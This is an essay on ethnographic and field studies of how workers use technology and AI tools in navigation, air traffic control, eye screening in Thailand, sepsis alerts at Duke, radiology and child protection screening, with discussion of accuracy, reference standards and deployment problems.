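The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on US Navy ships in the 1980s and published the results as *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Before satellite navigation took over, a team worked out the ship's position every few minutes when it was near land. Sailors on either side of the ship aimed a telescopic sight at landmarks and read off each one's bearing, its direction in degrees from north. They reported the bearings by telephone to a recorder, who wrote them in a log. A plotter then drew a line on the chart through each landmark at the reported angle. The ship must be on every line, so three lines should cross at one point. In practice they form a small triangle, and a large triangle means somebody has made a mistake.

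The team worked out the ship's position together. Hutchins treated the sailors, the telephone, the log and the chart as a single system that computes, and traced each bearing from the sighting to a spoken number, a written number and a pencil line. On this view, some of the team's memory is in the log and some of its error-checking is in the triangle on the chart. The shared telephone line also let others hear when a sailor named the wrong landmark, and beginners learned the job by listening to it. A satellite receiver gives a better position than the team could, but a ship that relies on it no longer has those checks or that training.

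Hutchins was on board when an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass as a ship entered harbour. The sailors could then measure only relative bearings, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. To get a true bearing, the team had to add four numbers:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation is the error that the ship's own metal causes in a magnetic compass, and variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north. A landmark's true bearing is the sum of its relative bearing, the ship's heading, the deviation and the variation. If these are 40°, 300°, 1° and 14°, the true bearing is 355°. Three landmarks require nine additions, or five if somebody first adds up the heading, deviation and variation, which are the same for every landmark.

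The plotter and the recorder's first attempts to share out these sums were chaotic, but they eventually settled into a stable routine. According to Hutchins, neither of them had designed the division of labour. Each had adjusted to what the other passed him, and the team was using the new arrangement before anyone in it could have described it. An interviewer who later asked the two men how they had planned it would have wrongly assumed that there was a plan.

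### The critical decision method

Observation reveals little about decisions that are rare, quick and silent. A researcher may wait months to see a fire commander order a crew out of a building, and even then won't see the reasoning behind the order. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method for such cases, and Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described it in a 1989 paper. The interviewer takes an experienced person through one real incident several times, in more detail each time. The interview often lasts about two hours.

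1. Choose an incident. The interviewer asks for a case in which the person's own judgement affected the outcome, preferably one that a less experienced colleague might have handled differently. The person then tells the story with few interruptions.
2. Build a timeline. The interviewer repeats the story back and the person corrects it. Together they put the events in order and mark the points at which the person made a decision or came to see the situation differently.
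3. Probe each decision. What could you see and hear at that moment? What did you expect to happen next? Did it remind you of an earlier case? Did you consider doing anything else, and why didn't you?
4. Ask "what if". Would you have given the same order if the smoke had been lighter? What would a beginner have missed?

The method reveals the cues a person noticed, what they expected, and the options they rejected or never considered. Klein's team found that fire commanders seldom compared options. They usually recognised a situation as familiar and took the first course of action that seemed workable. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in 1993 with nurses who cared for premature babies. The nurses described signs of infection that were missing from the medical literature of the time and that an observer could not have identified just by watching them work.

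The answers still rely on memory, and people tend to remember their actions as more orderly than they were, as Suchman pointed out. The timeline and the specific questions help make the account more precise but can't remove this problem. The choice of incident also favours memorable cases over ordinary shifts, in which an operator may gradually stop checking something.

### From field notes to a design

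The Lancaster engineers built a prototype based on the fieldwork. The controller moved each new strip into place by hand, and the computer only made room for it. The software chose the colour of the strip's border and checked the flight data for inconsistencies, but an assistant still passed the strip to the controller so that a person could check it too. The engineers did not let controllers customise the display, because colleagues walking past had to be able to read the strips at a glance. Controllers who tried the prototype liked it, although the team never connected it to a radar simulator.

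The engineers had hoped the ethnographer could stand in for controllers when testing the system. The ethnographer found some fairly minor problems, but real controllers found major defects when they tried it. Sommerville and colleagues attributed this to technical aspects of the job that nobody picks up by watching. The case suggests that even an observer who has spent a long time in a workplace cannot speak for the people in it.

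The ethnographers complained that their findings were hard to turn into the requirements that programmers work from, which state what a system must do. Hughes, Randall and Shapiro titled a 1992 paper "Faltering from Ethnography to Design". In another, *From ethnographic record to system design* (1992), they discuss how far an ethnographer can act as a "bridge" between users and designers, and the conflicts of interest that technical change creates.

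The engineers report that they asked the sociologists which features were critical. The sociologists struggled to answer because they thought the work made sense only as a whole. The engineers accepted this but still had to leave something out. The fieldwork mostly gave them constraints, such as not sorting the strips automatically, which ruled out bad designs but didn't supply a good one. The field notes were of little use to anyone but their author, and the process was slow and expensive.

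*Reinventing the Familiar* (Mackay, Fayard and colleagues, 1998) describes a year of work with controllers on prototypes that would keep the paper strips and link them to a computer. Most of the industry moved away from paper instead. *The coordinative functions of flight strips*, a study of the Copenhagen control centre, had argued that closer integration with the computer could be beneficial if the new system preserved the strips' role in coordination.

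By 2020 digital strips had replaced paper in European centres for lower airspace. In *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*, Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020) point out that ethnographers had predicted a radical change in controllers' work. The three researchers knew of nobody who had checked this prediction. They visited controllers at work and found that recording information had become faster. Pilots' radio calls still gave controllers a good deal of information that no display showed, and controllers sometimes went beyond the standard protocol as a result. Paper was evidently not indispensable, but it is less clear whether the early warnings helped make the digital systems better.

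Some of the lessons did reach the industry. *Replacing paper strips with digital* (2017), by NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, describes the change at its London Terminal Control room. Controllers and assistants took part throughout the design, and NATS tested the system in simulators. One aim was to reduce the number of phone calls between controllers, which take time. But Mackay had noticed that planning controllers on the phone were also talking for the benefit of the colleague beside them, so an electronic message that replaces a call has to inform that colleague too.

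Paper has not quite disappeared. In *Back to the Future*, Domogala (2024) found a company selling paper strips at a trade fair in Geneva, among stands for the latest digital tools. By then, European researchers were developing an AI assistant to help controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft.

### What regulators ask about AI

Aviation has the most detailed guidance of the three industries. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It asks applicants to give users explanations at the right time and level of detail, support users' awareness of the situation, and manage human error. Applicants should also assess the risk that users will lose skills and address it through training. In late 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications. The US Federal Aviation Administration's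 2024 roadmap on AI safety warns against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with people.

Nuclear regulators rely largely on human-factors reviews that predate the current interest in AI. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects applicants to review operating experience, analyse operators' tasks and test the finished control room with real crews on a simulator. The simulator test measures the crew and the equipment together, unlike the accuracy declaration in the EU's AI Act. Separate NRC research covers digital displays and controls that degrade or fail, and whether the interface helps staff notice the problem. The same concern would apply to an AI that kept giving plausible advice after a sensor had failed. The American, British and Canadian regulators also published joint, non-binding advice on AI in 2024 that covers human and organisational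 factors.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) distinguishes four degrees of autonomy for ships, from decision support for a crew on board to a ship that operates by itself. In 2025 it agreed on a timetable for a voluntary code on autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032. The drafts include a chapter on the human element. None of these bodies asks for fieldwork comparable to Mackay's four months in a control room.

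### What seafarers say about an AI assistant

A questionnaire is far cheaper than fieldwork. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy about an AI assistant that advises on avoiding collisions. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of a simple traffic situation and a crowded one, first without advice and then with the assistant's recommendation and some of the reasons for it.

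Most respondents were comfortable with technology, and the survey found no significant difference between age groups. Their trust in the assistant was moderate and almost the same in both situations. In written comments, they valued help with building a picture of the traffic but worried about faulty sensors and loss of skill. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another feared that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic.

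These worries are sensible and close to Bainbridge's, but the survey can't show how the same officers would behave with the assistant on a bridge at night. Respondents tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing its advice, but they had little reason to change them, because the researchers had made the advice correct every time and most respondents had already reached the right answer. The survey therefore didn't test whether they would judge the advice independently or catch a mistake. At Maastricht, too, a questionnaire about trust in the electronic strips could easily have missed that hardly anyone used them.

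Jirak and colleagues acknowledge that still images may have been too unrealistic and suggest short videos or simple online demonstrations for future surveys. These would make the traffic more lifelike, but officers would still be answering questions about an assistant they had never worked with.

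## Clinics: eye screening in Thailand and sepsis alerts at Duke

Google researchers installed an AI system in eleven Thai clinics, and observed and interviewed the nurses there both before the system arrived and while they used it. Two other studies measured the system's accuracy in Thailand, one on stored photographs and one on patients in clinics. AI systems are rarely studied in all three ways.

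The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes if not treated early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including only 200 retina specialists. Half of these doctors worked in Bangkok, and most patients lived 100 kilometres or more from a provincial hospital. The health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013 to reach at least 60 per cent of patients, but in its first years it reached fewer than half, partly because too few people were trained to grade the photographs.

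### The test on stored photographs

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, ran the system on the programme's photographs of 7,517 patients. They compared its grades with those of 13 of the programme's human graders, one from each health region. Some were ophthalmologists and some were trained nurses or technicians. The main question was whether an image showed moderate or worse retinopathy, the level at which the patient should see a specialist.

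On 25,326 images, the system had a sensitivity of 96.8 per cent, compared with 73.4 per cent for the graders. Its specificity, the share of images without such disease that it correctly cleared, was slightly lower than the graders', at 95.6 per cent against 98.0. Individual graders caught between 41 and 91 per cent of the diseased eyes in their region's images.

These figures depend on how the researchers decided which answers were right. Retinal specialists decided the cases where the system and the grader disagreed and at least one had found moderate or worse disease. Where the two agreed, the researchers generally took the shared answer as correct, so a diseased eye that both had missed counted as a correct answer for both. The specialists also reviewed a 5 per cent sample of the agreed cases. From that sample, the researchers estimated the system's sensitivity at 86.2 per cent and the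 graders' at 61.1 per cent. By this estimate, the system still outperformed the graders, but it missed about one diseased eye in seven instead of one in thirty.

The researchers had started with 29,943 images and excluded 4,595 of them, about 15 per cent, because the grader, the system or both had judged them too poor to grade. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledged that this may have inflated the system's performance. They had allowed for 20 per cent of images to be unusable when they planned the study. Excluding an image from a stored dataset has no consequences for the patient, but in a clinic the nurse has to decide what to do next for a patient whose image can't be graded.

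### Eight months in eleven clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what nurses did next. Emma Beede was a researcher at Google, which had developed the system. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), she writes that the team visited the clinics regularly over eight months, interviewed nurses and observed them screening patients.

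Before the clinics had the AI, nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, usually elsewhere. Most nurses felt they could tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how badly. They emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and typically got answers one or two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message and usually got an answer within days. The AI could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

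Beede and colleagues report that, besides speed, the nurses wanted to compare their own assessments with the system's and so get better at grading. Several also wanted to use its results as evidence with their clinics' doctors, who tended to dismiss what nurses told them. "They don't believe us," one nurse explained. The nurses wanted support from a system that the 2019 test had treated as a competitor to human graders.

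In use, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality to avoid unreliable results. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it.

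Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload every image for processing. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning. The clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses also discouraged patients from joining the study because of the travel, time and cost that a referral might involve. To the researchers, this was interference with recruitment, but the nurses knew how far their patients would have to travel and were trying to protect them.

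The system may have been right to reject the images. In the 2019 test, retinal specialists reviewed a sample of about 1,000 images that either the system or the grader, but not both, considered too poor to grade. They agreed with the system 71 per cent of the time. But a patient whose photograph is too dark to rule out disease does not necessarily need to make a long journey. After seeing what was happening, the Google team changed the study's rules so that an eye specialist first reviewed the rejected image alongside the patient's medical records. This prevented some unnecessary journeys without changing the model.

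The fieldwork also showed benefits. Nurses could identify a patient who needed treatment and refer them straight away. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients cared little whether a person or a machine read their photographs. Because Beede and colleagues worked for the company whose product they were studying, a reader might be wary of their praise, but their criticisms are more credible.

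### What a robustness test could have caught

An assessor could have tested robustness to poor lighting by darkening the stored photographs, or taking new ones in a few clinics, and running the system on them. The result would have depended on what the assessor measured, because a system that rejects many difficult images can keep a high sensitivity on the rest and so may look robust.

Suppose that 1,000 patients attend, 100 of them have disease that needs a specialist, and the system rejects the photographs of one patient in five, regardless of disease. It then grades 80 patients with the disease and 720 without it. If its sensitivity is 97 per cent and its specificity 96 per cent, roughly as in the 2019 test, it correctly flags 78 patients and raises 29 false alarms. If the clinic also refers everyone whose photographs were rejected, another 180 people without the disease have to travel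 to see a specialist. Rejected photographs would then cause about six times as many unnecessary journeys as false alarms do, but sensitivity and specificity would not count the journeys caused by rejections, because both are calculated only on graded photographs.

Assessors could also have tested for slow connections if they had treated the clinic's internet line as part of the system. They had little reason to do so while they were working with stored photographs. Had they run such a test, they would have learned how long an upload took, but not that patients were queuing from six in the morning.

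Altering the images would not have revealed the burden of the patients' journeys. How much trouble a rejected image causes depends on where the specialists work, how much losing a day's wages matters to the patient and what the rules require the nurse to do. An assessor who knew all this could have estimated the burden in advance from a map and the expected rejection rate. Some nurses also steered patients away from the study before there was any image to test, which an assessor could learn only by being in the clinic or asking the nurses.

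Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, notes that the team did fieldwork both before and after deployment, but argues that it should have used more human-centred methods beforehand to shape the system, because the nurses and patients could have warned it about the problems. This seems right about the lighting and the connections, which a short trial in one clinic would probably have revealed. The argument is less convincing about the nurses' attitude to enrolment, because they were reacting to a study already under way. The fieldwork was also part of a supervised trial before wider use, so the team found these problems fairly early.

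Regulators had not required any of it. According to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the tool received its CE mark, the European approval for medical devices, in 2018. MIT Technology Review noted that the approval also covered Thailand, and that European and US rules focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require proof that an AI improved patients' outcomes.

### The prospective study

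Doctors and Google researchers were measuring the system's accuracy on new patients while Beede's team was visiting clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result during the patient's visit, and a retina specialist from the region read every image afterwards as a safety check. Other specialists supplied the reference answers.

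The system was correct about sight-threatening disease 94.7 per cent of the time and the regional specialists 93.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The system was more sensitive than the specialists and had nearly the same specificity.

| Study and condition | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, moderate or worse retinopathy | AI | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| | Regional graders | 73.4% | 98.0% |
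| 2019, adjusted for unreviewed cases | AI | 86.2% | 93.4% |
| | Regional graders | 61.1% | 95.9% |
| 2022, sight-threatening disease | AI | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| | Retina specialists | 84.8% | 95.5% |

The two studies set different thresholds for disease, so the table does not show whether the system did better in clinics or on stored images. The system compared well with human readers in both studies, and in the second those readers were specialists, whom most of the clinics did not have. The problems that nurses described could occur even when the system was highly accurate.

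Some of those problems appear elsewhere in the results. In the study, 2,412 patients, or 31.5 per cent, were referred to a specialist because of retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. The accuracy figure alone does not show how many patients were referred. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), a review of the field, puts the share of rejected images at between 8 and 39 per cent. That range is so wide that an average rejection rate would be a poor guide to the rate at any particular clinic.

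The nurses' influence on enrolment is harder to trace. The researchers' count starts with the 7,940 patients they considered for inclusion, so it may omit people a nurse had already talked out of taking part. If those were mainly the patients who lived furthest away, the study would underestimate how much trouble referrals caused. Nobody knows how many there were, so the effect could be negligible.

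In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted the accuracy results but called the wider advantages "implied but unproven". For example, an immediate result might persuade more patients to keep their specialist appointments, but the study had not shown this. They added that a correct referral does not help a patient if no specialist is available to treat them. The study itself concluded that anyone introducing such a system must take account of workflows and of social and environmental conditions, much as Beede and colleagues had recommended.

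### Sepsis alerts at Duke

Nurses and doctors at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina helped design their system, Sepsis Watch, whereas the Thai nurses received one that engineers had largely finished. Sepsis Watch is meant to identify patients with sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that is treatable but hard to recognise early. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital spent more than two years preparing the system before launching it in the emergency department on 5 November 2018.

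The model calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical history, test results, vital signs and medication, and updated it every hour. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a qualitative study from 2020, this risk was the chance that the patient would meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checked every five minutes whether any patient already met that definition.

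An earlier warning system at Duke had sent so many alerts that staff grew tired of them, and it had not improved patients' outcomes. The Sepsis Watch team therefore sent its alerts to the rapid response nurses, a mobile team that treats deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, rather than to the emergency doctors. A nurse followed the patients on a tablet, where a red card meant a high risk of sepsis and a black card meant that the patient met the criteria for it. The nurse phoned an emergency doctor about each of these patients, and the doctor decided whether to treat. For patients under treatment, the nurse then tracked the steps that staff had to complete within three and six hours.

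The first version of the software had a "snooze" function that hid a patient for twelve hours. The designers removed it on the nurses' advice and kept all patients visible. Duke thus did much of what Okolo recommends, but difficulties still appeared once the tool was in use.

### Repair work

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who spoke at the National Academies workshop, followed the project with Elizabeth Anne Watkins for Data & Society, a research institute in New York. In *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), they argue that a new technology disrupts working relationships as well as procedures, and that somebody has to mend them before the technology can function. They call this repair work, and at Duke the rapid response nurses did most of it.

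Nurses using Sepsis Watch had to call a doctor in another department, who usually ranked above them, about a risk score the doctor had not asked for. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a 2020 press article, the nurse Dina Sarro recalls being asked why the AI had picked out a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says.

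This difficulty came from a reasonable design decision. The hospital's clinical leaders wanted as many of the alerts as possible to be correct, and were willing to accept a model whose results were hard to explain to achieve this. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes but that treatment is largely the same for all of them. A doctor might not need an explanation to treat sepsis, but might well want one before taking a nurse's call seriously, and the nurse had to make that call without one.

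The nurses learned how and when to pass on a score. *Disruption and Repair*, Data & Society's announcement of a talk with Sarro and Elish, mentions that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins describe them as mediating between professional ranks and managing their own and other people's feelings as part of the job, which is known as emotional labour. The aim was not to restore the old arrangements, since a tool that left everyone's habits alone would not have changed how the hospital treated sepsis. An essay that McNealy (2020) forwarded to a mailing list about maintenance, in *Sepsis Watch in Practice*, makes this point explicitly.

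The nurses' role was partly planned. The official workflow included the telephone calls, and Sendak and colleagues emphasise the effort that went into training, defining responsibilities and building trust. But a workflow diagram can specify that a nurse calls a doctor without specifying how to do it when the doctor is busy and doesn't believe the score. The nurses had to work that out themselves, and this work is easy to overlook in an account of what it takes to run the system.

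*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, cites a daily average of 14 patients who met the sepsis criteria and seven more at high risk. At one call per patient, that makes 21 calls a day. The hospital recorded that the software was available for 99.34 per cent of the six-month pilot, which implies about 29 hours of downtime. Such a record would not include whether a nurse had waited ten minutes for a better time to call.

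Elish and Watkins studied one hospital, and they relied partly on what nurses said about their own skill in handling doctors. Elish and Sarro also both co-wrote the hospital's own paper on Sepsis Watch. Elish's closeness to the project gave her good access, but a more distant researcher might have asked more insistently whether the nurses' tact changed what doctors did. Comparing calls by experienced and inexperienced nurses, for example, might have shown whether doctors confirmed sepsis sooner when the caller knew how to approach them.

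There is even less evidence about Sepsis Watch's effect on patients. Sendak and colleagues describe the launch and the plans for evaluating the tool, not its effect on survival or treatment. The 2025 review says Sepsis Watch improved compliance with treatment guidelines, and reports that 62 per cent of patients received antibiotics within three hours and 90 per cent had the required blood cultures. As the review words it, however, these percentages describe care before the hospital introduced the system, so they are a baseline and do not show that compliance improved.

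### The two programmes by 2026

Both models date from the 2010s, and their accuracy doesn't show what newer models can do. Google still licensed the eye-screening model to partners in India and Thailand and, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant, agreed to work with the Thai health ministry to introduce it in public hospitals. In 2025 Jackie Wang, Google's country director for Thailand, announced in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* a partnership with the company Perceptra to provide about a million free screenings over ten years in Thai communities with few resources.

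Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that by March 2026 the model had supported more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia. They add that patients can receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. The total does not show how many photographs the system rejected, or how many of the patients it referred saw a specialist.

Other research suggests that an immediate result can make patients more likely to complete their eye examination. A review in Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes. All of those offered AI screening on the spot completed the examination, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to an eye-care provider as usual. But false-alarm rates vary widely among commercial systems. When researchers tested eight of them on 201,438 screening visits in London, the systems wrongly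 flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 per cent of the visits without any retinopathy. A clinic using the system with the highest rate would send its human graders many photographs that show no retinopathy.

There is less evidence of what became of Sepsis Watch. Duke was still using it in 2020, and the press article gave much of the credit to Sarro and the other nurses. Researchers have since tested the model on records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system, to see whether it also works on patients outside Duke. The 2025 review still describes the tool as under evaluation, but it relies on the hospital's 2020 paper.

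## Radiology and child protection: accuracy and bias seen from the desk

The Thai eye-screening system's measured sensitivity depended on how researchers had decided which answers were right. Fieldworkers in an American radiology department saw doctors face the same problem with five other AI tools. In child protection, researchers observed workers and analysed their decisions to learn how much of the racial gap in an algorithm's scores carried over into investigations.

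### Five tools with good published results

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 managers for eleven months in 2019 at a large US hospital they call Urbanside. They sat in on 31 meetings about AI tools and conducted 22 interviews. The managers were physicians, most of whom still read scans. Strong published results had attracted them to five tools.

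| Tool | Task | Published result | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | Outline three regions of a tumour | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | Estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists |
| Mammogram | Mark malignant areas | 0.93, beating radiologists by 0.11 | Biopsy |
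| Breast ultrasound | Classify a lump that the doctor has marked | 0.88, beating experts by about 0.05 | Biopsy, or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up |
| Chest X-ray | Identify disease so that urgent cases come first | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 categories, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists |

Most of these results are areas under the curve. The brain tumour figures come from a similar measure that suits outlines better.

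The managers treated the figures as shorthand for quality, as radiologists had long done when judging scanners. They then asked who had supplied the reference answers, because they trusted labels from experienced specialists more than labels from novices. Once satisfied, they ran pilots on the hospital's own scans, mostly with the opinions of one or two senior radiologists as the reference.

All five tools disappointed the managers. In one meeting, the brain tumour tool's outlines included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Part of the trouble may have been that the tools were being used in new conditions. The brain tumour tool's developers had worked with clean research images, and nobody had tested the bone age tool outside the hospital that developed it. While looking for explanations, the managers also began to ask what the reference answers left out.

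### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues use an old distinction from the study of expertise to explain the disappointment. Know-what is knowledge that people can state, such as the conclusion that a lump is malignant. Know-how is the practised skill of reaching and checking such a conclusion. A radiologist compares a scan with earlier ones, reads the patient's history, and sometimes orders another test or phones a colleague. A reference label records the conclusion but none of this work. A model can therefore match experts' conclusions on a set of test images without having any of the methods experts use to catch their own mistakes.

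The managers found, for example, that the radiologists in the mammogram tool's study had not looked at patients' earlier mammograms, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the model. In a clinic, radiologists consider it malpractice to skip the earlier images. Lebovitz and colleagues present the omission as a weakness in the labels, but they also list biopsies as the tool's published reference standard. The omission may therefore matter more for the claim that the tool beat radiologists by 0.11, because those radiologists worked under a restriction they wouldn't accept with real patients.

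Radiologists judge a child's bone age against different atlases of standard X-rays, and no biopsy can confirm the result. The same radiologist may also read one image differently on two occasions. "I have no idea how good we are," one manager said. When the managers checked one of the hospital's own tumour outlines, they found it patchy and described several different ways they would have drawn it.

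Testing a model against uncertain labels can overstate or understate its accuracy. Suppose experts' yes-or-no labels are right 85 per cent of the time. A model that copied the experts, mistakes included, would score 100 per cent against the labels but be right only 85 per cent of the time. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the experts', would agree with the labels on only 81.5 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15), so it would look worse than the copy despite being more accurate.

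The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's pilots, because the managers had judged the tools against the kind of standard they came to distrust. Poor agreement alone therefore did not prove a tool wrong, though an outline that includes the scalp is wrong by any standard. The fieldwork shows that the managers could learn little from the published scores about how useful the tools would be in their own departments, but it does not settle how accurate the tools were.

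Three of the five tools went forward anyway, each for a different reason. The managers thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on it. They hoped that using the bone-age tool would teach them more about bone age. With the chest X-ray tool, a false alarm would only move a patient up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. The future of the two breast tools was less certain. The ultrasound tool, for instance, required the radiologist to draw a box around each lump, which took time for no clear benefit.

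### Second opinions in three departments

At the same hospital, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists who already used AI in their daily work. The researchers spent more than 500 hours in three departments over ten months and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, which came without an explanation and differed from their opinion in most cases.

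Radiologists looking for lung cancer search CT scans for nodules, small white spots that resemble the hundreds of normal blood vessels and bits of bone on the same scan. When the AI circled a spot they hadn't reported, they scrolled through the neighbouring slices, since a vessel continues from one slice to the next but a nodule stops abruptly. They also changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected circled spots and added the other two to the diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call these habits "AI interrogation practices". They often let the radiologists work out whether a spot was a nodule, even though the radiologists could not find out why the software had marked it.

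Breast radiologists mostly ignored their AI. Each read mammograms from more than 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes per patient, and the software marked many areas they had already judged harmless. They glanced at these marks and, as one put it, "blew them off". They also wouldn't call off a biopsy just because the software had left a worrying area unmarked. Some thought it was better than they were at seeing tiny calcium deposits, but it also marked many deposits that didn't matter.

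The bone age group had high hopes for the AI at first, because comparing an X-ray with an atlas seemed an ideal job for a computer. But the atlas goes up in one-year steps, and the AI gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, which the radiologists couldn't relate to their own method. When they disagreed with it, they looked at the same X-ray and atlas again and usually kept their original answer. One radiologist put a boy's bone age at 8 or 9 when the AI's estimate was nearly 10, looked again, and concluded that the AI's estimate was too high.

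The three groups had similar attitudes to AI, and all three tools were equally opaque. The researchers suggest that the lung group interrogated its tool's results because the AI found things that these radiologists knew they could miss, and because a CT scan can be examined from many angles, whereas a bone age assessment rests on one flat image. The breast group had plenty of images to examine but little time. Software that highlights the parts of the X-ray behind each bone age estimate existed, but the hospital hadn't installed it.

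The lung group used the AI most productively, in the sense that they changed some diagnoses because of it after reflection. Lebovitz and colleagues lacked the long-term patient records needed to show whether those changes were right, and they could not show that the breast group was wrong. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged the area benign after seeing new images. Following the AI might have spared this patient a second visit, but in another case it might have led a radiologist to miss a cancer.

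In the earlier joint miss-rate example, the person acted on every alarm. A radiologist who dismisses every extra mark from the AI will miss the same cancers as one working without it, however sensitive the tool is. A log of overruled results, of the kind NIST recommends, would record these dismissals, but it would not distinguish a lung radiologist who had examined a circled area and found bone from a breast radiologist who had barely looked.

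### Agreement rates from 100,000 scans

Larger datasets have the same limitation. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's positive findings and 97 per cent of its negative ones. They rejected 30 per cent of the positives at first and 12 per cent by the second year.

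The radiologists may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it so closely. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period, which makes the second explanation worth investigating. Agreement rates would look the same either way, but an observer could at least see whether radiologists still scrolled back through the slices before accepting a mark.

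An experiment suggests that AI can also weaken operators' know-how while they are using the AI. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not use. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it had the most useful information to add. When radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the history helped less in those cases than in others. A hospital that shows radiologists both can't assume that they will get the full benefit of the history.

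### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Accuracy was the radiology managers' main concern, while the most disputed question in child protection has been racial bias. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, state law requires an investigation of some reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, mainly those alleging abuse. For the rest, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, the screener and supervisor have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

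The tool's first version combined two models. One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The models used county records on earlier welfare cases, crime, behavioural health and public benefits. Each gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score in the family. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation. Supervisors could override the requirement if they documented their reasons, and did so for 21 per cent of the children concerned.

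In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated how many children workers would have investigated if the algorithm's score alone had decided. They assumed that workers would have investigated every child who scored 15 or more, the band that the tool labels high risk. Between August 2016 and May 2018, workers would then have investigated 71.0 per cent of the Black children in discretionary reports and 51.0 per cent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Using the tool with their own judgement, they investigated 61.8 per cent of the Black children and 52.8 per cent of the white children, a gap of 9 points.

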